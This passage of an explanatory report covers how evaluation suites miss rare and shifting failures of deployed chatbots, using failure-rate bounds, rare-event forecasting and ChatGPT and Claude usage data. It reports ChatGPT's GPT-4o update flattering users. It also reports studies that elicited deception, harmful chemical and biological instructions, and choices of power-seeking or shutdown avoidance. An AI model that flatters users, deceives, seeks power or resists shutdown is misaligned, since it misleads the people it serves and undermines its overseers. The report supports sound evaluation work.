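OpenAI missed the flattery partly because of its test inputs. It admits that its suites were not broad or deep enough to catch the problem, and that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, and a stand-alone prompt has no such history. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But the live A/B test included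 personal conversations and still missed the problem, because none of its measures tracked flattery. The expert testers came closest to finding it, because they judged the replies better, even though they had only a handful of unrepresentative conversations. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert testers.

### When unrepresentative prompts are the right choice

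Many evaluators would reply that their prompts are unrepresentative on purpose, because they want to stress a system or compare models under controlled conditions. A result from Sheahan and Carroll supports this reply. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, and an OpenAI model judged whether each answer contained any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool developed by Anthropic that generates conversations to provoke severe misbehaviour such as deception. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in extreme situations, or that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults such as invented facts. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is only weak evidence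 about severe misbehaviour.

The agreement also covers models from different companies and generations, which probably differ a lot in quality. They are easier to rank than successive OpenAI releases, for which OpenAI's difficult prompts did about as well as chance.

The reply is sound when the question is whether a system can be made to do something at all. A single set of working instructions for a biological weapon shows that a safeguard has failed, however few users would ask for one. The reply also holds when a failure is so harmful that a developer would fix it no matter how rarely it occurred. In both cases, the real product must be able to produce the failure. Some models failed the asthma case only when they had to answer with a single letter, a failure that a patient typing into a chatbot would never see.

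A clean result on a stress test does not show that ordinary use is safe, because the test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. OpenAI's safety tests for the GPT-4o update mainly covered users with bad intentions, but the people the update harmed or misled could have been asking for advice in good faith.

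## Rare failures and the volume of live traffic

Even a large random sample of real messages will usually miss a failure that is rare enough. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If a developer simulates 1 million conversations before release, there is about a 90% chance that the failure never appears (0.9999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905). If the product then handles a billion conversations a week, the failure will occur about 100 times a week.

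### The rule of three

A test without failures still limits how high the failure rate can be. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1−p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

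The approximation works because ln(1−p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a test would come back clean less than one time in 20. The true rate may also be far below 3/n, or zero, and a clean result isn't enough to tell which.

If 100,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003%. Sheahan and Carroll reversed this calculation for their WildChat sample and noted that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 responses.

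*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, a failure rate as low as 0.003% would still produce 540,000 failures a week.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate, in 18 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 54 million |
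| 100,000 | 0.003% | 540,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 5,400 |
| 54 billion | 1 in 18 billion | 1 |

The last row equals three full weeks of traffic. A developer would have to run that many trials to show by testing alone that a product fails no more than once a week.

More traffic also produces more failures, even when the system stays the same. Chatterji and colleagues counted 451 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. At a constant failure rate of 0.003%, that growth would have raised the number of failures per week from about 95,000 to about 552,000.

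Fewer message counts are available after July 2025. OpenAI soon reported over 3 billion messages a day, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, and Feedough's *OpenAI Statistics* dates that figure to August 2025. That is at least 21 billion messages a week, or 630,000 failures at a rate of 0.003%. In July 2026 OpenAI announced over 1 billion active users across all its products, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. If each of them sent about 26 messages a week, the average for ChatGPT users in July 2025, there would be 26 billion messages a week and about 770,000 possible failures. The average may have risen since, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

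### What the bound takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, because it multiplies (1−p) by itself n times. Suppose the 100,000 test replies come from 10,000 conversations of ten replies each, and that a model that fails in one reply fails in all ten replies of that conversation. Then the test contains only 10,000 independent trials, and the bound rises to 0.03%, which would allow up to 5.4 million failures a week. Replies in one conversation usually resemble each other only partly, so the correct bound would lie between 0.003% and 0.03%.

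Running the same prompts many times creates a similar problem. An evaluator can reach 100,000 trials by running 1,000 prompts 100 times each. If the model always fails on a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of live traffic, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of the 1,000 prompts is of that kind, and repeating the prompts doesn't change that. At ChatGPT's volume, that kind of prompt would arrive 18 million times a week.

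The bound also holds only if the sample is representative. A model could fail on everything the sample leaves out, as with the Yoruba messages missing from the example suite, so the upper bound for all traffic is roughly 3/n plus the omitted share. Williams and colleagues left conversations with file attachments out of their simulations for technical reasons. If these conversations contained 1% of all messages (a figure invented for illustration), up to 180 million of those messages could fail each week even if the sample showed no failures.

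An audit must also detect the failures in its sample. If a grading program catches only half of them, a clean result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 6/n, twice the limit given by the rule of three. Williams and colleagues were more cautious about new kinds of misbehaviour, which no grader yet looks for. They assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 samples, they calculated that each kind would need a rate of at least 0.00286%, or 20 appearances on average, to keep the combined chance of missing any of them below 5%. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%. Their audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour, but one just below the threshold could still occur about half a million times in 18 billion messages.

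### Estimating how much traffic is of an unseen kind

When the sample is representative, the rule of three covers every kind of input, including kinds missing from the sample. A developer who sorts a sample into kinds and writes test prompts for each kind loses that coverage, because the suite contains only the kinds in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate measures how much traffic such a suite leaves out.

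Suppose a shop's support chatbot has received 20 messages: eight about passwords, five about refunds, three about late deliveries, two about address changes, one about a gift card and one asking the shop to delete personal data. Two kinds have appeared once. The estimated chance that the next message is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of messages, or 2/20 = 10%.

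To see why, take one of the 20 messages out at random and ask whether the other 19 include its kind. They fail to do so only if it is the gift card message or the data request, which happens two times in 20. The same reasoning holds for any set of kinds. If kind k makes up a share p_k of traffic, and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in n independent messages, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right]=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

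The right-hand side is the chance that a new message is of a kind that n−1 earlier messages did not include. The estimate is therefore correct on average, whatever the shares are. It is rough for a sample this small, since one more or one fewer message that was the only one of its kind would have changed it to 15% or 5%.

If the shop's developer wrote a thousand test prompts for each of the six kinds, the suite would still leave out about a tenth of live messages. The chatbot could fail on all of those and still get a perfect score on the suite. With a sample of 100,000 messages in which 200 kinds appeared once, the estimated share left out would be only 0.2%, but 0.2% of ChatGPT's traffic was 36 million messages a week.

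The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind of message. If only messages that match word for word are the same kind, nearly every long message is new and the estimate approaches 100%. If all messages fall under one kind, such as "customer enquiry", it is zero. The most useful definition groups messages on which the system behaves alike, but a developer may not know in advance which messages those are. The sample also has to come from live traffic, because the number of kinds with a single prompt in a written suite depends on the author's choices and is unrelated to what users will send next.

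### Forecasting failures from near-failures

A model that passes all 1,000 prompts in a test may have come much closer to failing on some than on others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in a four-step method to forecast how a model will behave when it receives far more prompts. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

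1. Draw prompts from the distribution that the model will meet in use, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to generate many responses and count. A cheaper way is to calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful reply.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero.
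3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It allows three families of tail, and in one of them, the Gumbel family, this relationship is approximately a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use. Among n prompts the worst is roughly a one-in-n case, so setting S = 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

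Suppose that, among 1,000 prompts, the top 1% each have a probability p of at least 1 in 100,000 of producing a harmful behaviour, and the worst has a p of 1 in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 11.5 to 9.2, or by a fifth, for a tenfold increase in prompts. At that rate, two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 prompts, lower it to 5.9, or a p of 0.28%. The developer would expect the worst of those prompts to produce the harmful behaviour about once in 360 attempts, even though no test response had shown it.

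Many small probabilities can add up to a large one. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. They forecast it as well as the share of prompts whose chance of producing a failure exceeds a chosen threshold.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. For aggregate risk, the comparison went up to 500,000, with the same requests drawn repeatedly. The method fits a line to the ten worst test prompts, and for comparison the researchers also fitted a log-normal model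 to all of the test prompts. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Average error, ten-worst method | Average error, log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| p of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

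An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Yet 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. Accuracy improved with more test prompts, and 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

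Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed reply, such as a particular sentence about making chlorine gas. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for keywords. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst prompt would elicit the behaviour in more than half of its replies.

They also tried a less hostile setting, in which 100,000 system prompts gave the model different jobs and personalities, and multiple-choice questions offered it options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test set had made the harmful option the more likely one. These are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

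Jones and colleagues are optimistic in expecting the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Going from 1,000 prompts to 18 billion is a factor of 18 million, while their tests covered a factor of about a thousand. In the example above, extending the line to 18 billion prompts gives the worst one a p of 16%. If −ln p fell by 15% or 25% with each tenfold step instead of 20%, p would be 6% or 32%, and ten data points can hardly determine the slope that precisely. The method also assumes that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution, which will not hold when attackers adjust their requests to the model.

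Later researchers have mainly improved the first step. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make it unsafe, then sample replies from the altered version. They apply importance weighting to these replies, rather than to prompts, to estimate how often the original model would produce the harm. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's weights.

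Their experiments also show how much a test with one reply per prompt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely reply to each. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, it answered 74.0% of them at least once. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst of 25 paraphrases. A developer who uses the Good-Turing estimate and sorts messages by subject would count the original request and its paraphrases as one kind of message.

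Angell and colleagues report that estimates from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests were good predictors of the worst cases among the other 70%. This is much easier than forecasting live use, because the 70% was only about twice as large as the 30% and could contain paraphrases of the same requests.

Other work has looked for estimates that take less computation or are more predictable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw more of their samples from partly written replies that seem to be heading towards the failure, so they do not need an unsafe version. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate the probability of a single rare event, and its estimates could be used as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*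 (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that its tail is easier to forecast.

### Mental-health emergencies among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the small shares of users and messages that show possible signs of three kinds of distress. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the number in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), and the message counts assume the July 2025 volume.

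| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Users a week | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the second row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs. A random test sample of 1,000 messages would have a 90% chance of containing none that suggested psychosis or mania.

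These figures describe users in distress and do not measure how often ChatGPT responded badly to them. OpenAI reports that its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. If ChatGPT failed on 1% (again an invented figure) of the 9 million messages, 90,000 replies a week would be inadequate.

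The shares are uncertain, since a small error rate in the classifier can produce as many false alarms as there are real cases. Suppose 100 in a million messages really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. It would flag about 190 messages, fewer than half of them correctly, and the measured share would be almost double the true one. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour change. If the 2025 shares still applied to a billion weekly users, 700,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

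OpenAI also estimates that the update cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Even with such a large improvement, the number of inadequate replies can rise if traffic grows enough. If messages on these topics increased by a factor of 5.8, as ChatGPT's consumer traffic did between June 2024 and June 2025, there would be about twice as many inadequate replies as before, even at 35% of the earlier rate.

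### Severity and counts

Like the failure rates of versions A and B, these counts weight all failures equally, so on their own they are a poor measure of risk. If each of 540,000 failures is a wrong date that wastes a minute of someone's time, the weekly loss is 9,000 hours spread over hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's categories for people planning suicide and people who have become too attached to a chatbot each include 0.15% of users, but a bad reply is likely to be much more dangerous for someone in the first group.

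The remedy is to define failures by severity and calculate a separate bound for each level. The rule of three works for this, but 100,000 trials with no failures give the same bound of 0.003% at every level. That bound is low enough for errors such as wrong dates but nearly useless for failures that might kill someone.

For the worst failures, a developer needs to know the chance that even one will occur. If each use has probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1−p)^N, or about Np when it is small. To keep this chance below q, p must be below q/N. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 3N/q trials without a failure. If q is 1%, the test has to be 300 times as large as the use it covers, so testing for one year of ChatGPT use would take 300 years of traffic at the same volume.

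Evidence about catastrophic failures therefore has to come from methods other than counting clean trials, such as deliberately searching for weaknesses or forecasting from near-failures. Williams and colleagues also suggest importance weighting, which draws more of the sample from conversations where misbehaviour is likely. They add that even this would not be enough if a new model had abilities that old conversations do not exercise.

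## How a growing user base changes the mix of inputs

As a product grows, some of its extra traffic comes from new users, who may ask for different things than earlier users do. Overall usage can then change even if no individual changes their habits, which is called a composition effect. This can make a test suite out of date even if everyone who used the product when its developer wrote the suite still uses it in the same way.

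### Separating new users from new habits

Divide the users into groups. Let w_g be group g's share of all messages, and s_g the share of that group's messages that are of some kind, such as coding requests. The overall share S is the sum of w_g × s_g over the groups. Between period 0 and period 1 it changes by

$$\Delta S=\underbrace{\sum_g \left(w_g^{1}-w_g^{0}\right)s_g^{0}}_{\text{composition}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w_g^{1}\left(s_g^{1}-s_g^{0}\right)}_{\text{change within groups}}$$

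Suppose coding requests make up 40% of early users' messages and 10% of later users' messages. When later users send 20% of the traffic, coding makes up 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of it. Once they send 60%, coding makes up 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%. The composition term is −0.4 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = −12 points, which is the whole change. Nobody changed habits, but a developer who saw only the totals might think users had lost interest in coding.

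If habits change as well, the split between composition and habits depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose early users also cut coding from 40% to 30% of their messages, so that the overall share ends at 18%. The formula above attributes 12 points of the 16-point fall to composition and 4 to changed habits. An equally valid version, which uses the old weights to calculate the effect of habits and the new shares to calculate the effect of composition, attributes 8 points to each. Analysts often average the two results, which here gives 10 points for composition and 6 for habits.

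The distinction matters most for forecasting. A developer who expects later users to reach 80% of traffic can predict that coding will fall to 16% and reweight a test suite in advance. Sign-up records don't help predict changes in people's habits.

### The ChatGPT usage study

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, provides the most detailed public evidence on this, using OpenAI's own records of its consumer plans. The study sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. A program removed personal details, and an OpenAI model then labelled each message by topic, purpose and whether it seemed to concern paid work. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, since a message such as "10 more" is unclear by itself.

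No researcher read any of the messages, which protected users but meant the researchers couldn't check the labels on ChatGPT traffic themselves. Instead, they compared the model's labels with human labels on WildChat conversations, though WildChat's users may word their requests differently. For users' jobs and education, an outside vendor used public records on about 130,000 users and released only totals for groups of at least 100 people.

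ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users a year after its launch in November 2022, almost 350 million after two years and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. The newcomers differed from the first users. In the first few months, about 80% of the weekly users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 only 48% did. Between May 2024 and May 2025, adoption grew disproportionately in countries with a GDP per head of $10,000 to $40,000. According to OpenAI's research summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest. Growth rates tend to be higher from a small base, so this doesn't mean that most new users live in poor countries.

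These groups ask for different things, so a change in the mix of users can change the mix of requests. Users with typically feminine names sent relatively more requests for writing and practical guidance, while those with typically masculine names sent more for technical help. Among work-related messages, technical help made up 37% for people in computer occupations and about 8% for people outside computing, engineering and science. Work accounted for 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree and 48% from those with some graduate education. Both figures are well above the 27% for all consumer messages in June 2025, which suggests that people with public employment records are not typical users.

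Technical help fell from 12% of all messages in July 2024 to about 5% in July 2025. The growing share of women can explain only part of this drop. According to OpenAI, typically feminine names rose from 37% of classifiable users in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. In the most extreme case, everyone sends equally many messages and only users with masculine names ask for technical help. Those users would devote 12% / 0.63 = 19% of their messages to it at the start. If they kept doing so, the overall share would still be 0.48 × 19% = 9.1% at the end, so the growing share of women accounts for at most 3 of the 7 percentage points.

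### Whether new users caused the rise in personal use

In the study, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer traffic in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages also grew, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew faster, from 238 million to 1,911 million.

Those totals are compatible with a pure composition effect, in which new users alone produced the entire rise in the share of messages unrelated to work. If the people behind the 2024 traffic had sent exactly the same messages a year later, new users would have sent the other 2,176 million messages a day, of which 1,673 million, or 77%, were unrelated to work.

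Chatterji and colleagues tested whether newcomers had caused the rise by grouping users by sign-up date. Among people who had joined by the middle of 2024, the non-work share rose from about 53%, almost in step with the share for all users. Later cohorts had a somewhat higher non-work share, so newcomers contributed to the rise, but the researchers conclude that it came mainly from changes within cohorts. This is strong evidence that a developer could not have predicted the new mix from sign-ups alone.

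A rise in a cohort's non-work share is limited evidence that individuals changed their habits, because a cohort contains many kinds of people. In a cohort of two, one person might send ten work messages a day and the other ten personal ones. If the second person starts sending twenty, the non-work share rises from 50% to 67%, although neither has begun to ask for anything new. Messages per weekly user grew in every cohort in the study, so uneven growth like this could have contributed. The share can also change when people leave. Researchers would have to follow individual users to separate these effects from changed habits.

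The mix of inputs also changes when people move between products. Someone who used to paste code into ChatGPT may now use a coding agent, a program that edits files by itself, and send ChatGPT only personal questions. That person asks AI systems for the same things as before, but the consumer data show a fall in technical work. Chatterji and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the decline in technical help. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also says that Codex, the company's coding agent, is likely drawing technical work away. The shift is real for someone testing the consumer chatbot, whatever its cause, but the underlying model may serve both products and could still be receiving much of the coding work that seems to have disappeared.

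### User numbers and usage up to late 2026

eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) put ChatGPT at around 900 million weekly users in February 2026. It passed 1 billion in August and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. At a briefing in December OpenAI gave a figure of more than 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million people paying, as Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports. These are the company's own numbers, and they count accounts, which slightly outnumber people.

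If ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 1.2 billion in late 2026, at least 500 million of the later users, or 42%, were not using it weekly in July 2025. Their share of messages may be smaller, because people in the usage study who had signed up earlier consistently sent more. If half of all users are new and each sends half as many messages as an established user, new users send a third of all messages. The weights in the decomposition should therefore be shares of messages, and published user counts are only a rough substitute.

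OpenAI now publishes regular usage statistics called Signals. Version 3.0, from October 2026, uses a million messages a month from adults on consumer plans. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the non-work share in this series rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. The last figure is not directly comparable with the study's 73% for June 2025, and the difference does not show that work use recovered, because OpenAI recalculated the earlier months for the new series and the two series start from different levels.

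The discrepancy is large enough to warrant caution about all such figures. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* compared the two sources over nearly the same year.

| Share of consumer messages | Usage study, July 2024 to mid-2025 | Signals 3.0, July 2024 to June 2025 | Signals 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% to 24% | 34.1% to 25.7% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 14% to 24% | 16.7% to 18.3% | 20.2% |

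Both sources describe the same product and use the same instructions for the labelling model, yet requests for information rose by 10 points in one and 1.6 in the other. Search Engine Journal found no explanation in the release. Sampling may partly explain the difference, since the study took one message from each conversation, so a quick question counts as much as an hour-long exchange. But that should have raised the study's figure for information requests in both years, and in July 2024 its figure was lower than the other source's. A developer who used one series to set the proportions of a test suite would get a noticeably different suite than if they had used the other.

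OpenAI also reports that people who joined between October 2025 and May 2026 doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried within six months of signing up. Unlike the cohort data, this figure follows the same people over time. However, the count is cumulative, so it cannot fall and can rise even when habits are stable. Someone who asks for a recipe every week and help with a tax form once a year can try more kinds of task in six months than in the first four weeks.

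### Consumer, business and programming-interface traffic

A company's own software can also send text to a language model through a programming interface (API) and use the reply, without anyone typing. The software might send thousands of invoices a day, each with the same instructions.

Anthropic's Economic Index report (2026) compared traffic to its Claude models from the consumer site and the API in November 2025. Tasks mostly related to coding made up 34% of conversations on the consumer site and 46% of API traffic. The API traffic was also more concentrated. Its ten most common tasks accounted for 32% of records, up from 28% three months before, compared with 24% for the top ten on the consumer site. Slightly more than half of conversations on the consumer site involved users working through a task with Claude or learning from it, while companies using the API mostly handed over whole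 tasks.

For a test suite, the difference in how people use the replies may matter more than the difference in subject. A person can notice a wrong answer and ask again, but a program that files invoices may pass on the same mistake thousands of times before anyone looks. Because use is concentrated, one large customer can also change the overall mix by adding or withdrawing a single automated process. That would be a composition effect caused by a single "user".

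Consumer products differ from each other almost as much as they differ from API traffic. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the usage study, and Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) gives 4.6% for September 2026. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure with earlier Anthropic research, in which programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations, and attribute the gap partly to the companies having different users. The gap is also partly due to the Anthropic research covering only conversations that might involve a task from someone's job.

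Each published dataset omits traffic that a developer might need to know about.

| Dataset | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Usage study by Chatterji and colleagues | Free, Plus and Pro plans, May 2024 to mid-2025 | Business and education plans, people under 18, logged-out users, people who opted out of training, deleted conversations, banned accounts |
| OpenAI Signals 3.0 | Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, July 2024 to September 2026 | Enterprise plans, Codex, people under 18, deleted and opted-out accounts |
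| Anthropic's report | Claude's website and Anthropic's own API, November 2025 | Use of Claude through other companies' cloud services |

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* acknowledges that the exclusions probably lead it to understate business and technical use. Business customers already bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, according to its president, Greg Brockman, as reported in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news article on the company's finances. Excluding banned accounts matters for safety testing because it removes some of the people most likely to have misused the system.

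### What a suite modelled on early adopters misses

In a test suite that copied ChatGPT's traffic in July 2024, about half of the prompts would be for work and about a third would be for writing. By September 2026, those shares of traffic had fallen to 32.2% and 21.4%, and the largest topic was practical guidance, which includes tutoring, health questions and how-to advice, at 28.1%. The suite would have too few personal requests of the kind OpenAI admitted it had tested too little before its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

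Other languages are probably the largest omission from a test suite written in English. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Copying WildChat's mix of languages would not fix the omission, because its main languages after English are Chinese and Russian. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained the most in relative terms since July 2023.

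The age mix is changing too. In the usage study, users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages from people who had stated an age. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 has since risen in almost every country, by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. The ChatGPT datasets exclude people who say they are under 18, so a test suite based on them would have no prompts from declared minors.

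Later users aren't always less technical. Work is the most common use of Claude, but Anthropic found that the share of coursework was highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per head, and the share of personal use was highest in rich countries. It interprets this as an adoption curve, in which technical users and students come first and casual users later. If so, growth in a country that is new to the product would at first bring in more programmers and students, while growth in an established market would bring in more casual users. But the data compare countries at one time, and income could affect what people want for other reasons. User bases may also grow differently at different companies, so one may not predict another. Anthropic did not find low-use countries catching up with high-use ones between August and November 2025, whereas OpenAI reports its fastest relative growth in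 Africa and Asia.

An under-represented group makes a suite misleading only if the model performs differently for that group. Most of these usage figures are only indirect evidence of that, because they describe what people ask for and not how well the model answers each group. Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's replies tends to match that of the user's message, and suggests that better-educated countries may therefore benefit more. The match doesn't prove that less educated users get worse help, since a simple answer may suit a simple question. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues is more worrying, because members of the public got much worse results with the models than the models achieved when given a doctor's full description.

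Chatterji and colleagues had a model judge from each user's next message whether the previous reply had satisfied them. Satisfied reactions outnumbered dissatisfied ones by only 1.7 to 1 for images and other media, compared with more than 7 to 1 for chat and personal reflection. According to OpenAI, media requests make up more than a tenth of messages in Brazil and Colombia but 7.8% worldwide, so people there may be disappointed more often, unless image tools released since the study have closed the gap. The ratio was also low, at 2.7 to 1, for technical help, which early adopters asked for especially often. Across all topics, the ratio rose from about 3 to 1 in late 2024 to more than 4 to 1 in July 2025, while the number of users roughly doubled. Newcomers evidently did not lower the average, but better models could have hidden worse results for some of them, and the measure misses people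 who gave up after a bad reply.

The overall failure rate could therefore rise or fall as a product grows. Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, so newcomers with short, simple requests could lower the failure rate. More direct evidence comes from experiments that train a model on data from one group of users and test it on another. People's success may also depend on how long they have used a system.

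If later users do fare worse, results on a test suite with fixed proportions can improve while live results get worse. Suppose a new version cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.8% for early users and from 3% to 2.5% for later users. On a suite with 80% early-style and 20% later-style prompts, the failure rate falls from 1.4% to 1.14%. If later users meanwhile grow from 20% to 60% of traffic, the live rate rises from 1.4% to 0.4 × 0.8% + 0.6 × 2.5% = 1.82%. The overall rate rises even though the rate for each group falls, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

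Updating the proportions corrects the average but leaves too few prompts from small groups to measure their failure rates precisely. If a million of a billion users speak a language and send as many messages as everyone else, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would include about ten in that language. Even if the model handled all ten well, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that language would be 26%. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer would need about 300 prompts in that language without a failure, and would then have to give them less weight in the overall score.

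## How inputs drift over time, and how drift is measured

People who already use a system also change what they ask for, depending on the hour, the season and recent big events. A developer who notices such a change needs to know whether it will reverse, because a test suite updated to match a cyclical change would soon be out of date again. If the change is a lasting trend, an old suite becomes less representative every month.

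### Hours, weekends and school terms

Earlier reports in Anthropic's Economic Index each drew on a seven-day sample, but the June 2026 report draws on conversations from every day, so it can show patterns within a day or a week. In Claude's chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Business letters and slide decks became less common at weekends, while emotional support, medical questions and investment advice became more common. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked at about 5 a.m.

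A developer who built a test suite from Tuesday afternoon's traffic would have too few medical and emotional conversations, where a bad reply can do the most harm. Sampling traffic from whole weeks avoids this problem.

Yearly cycles are harder to sample. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot from January to 25 September 2025. Subjects related to schoolwork, such as science and language learning, became less prominent in the summer months, while entertainment rose. School holidays are the obvious explanation, but less than a year of data cannot show whether the pattern repeats every year. The paper also reports topics' ranks rather than their shares, so a topic can drop several places because of a tiny change in its share, or keep its place despite a large one.

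### Sudden jumps

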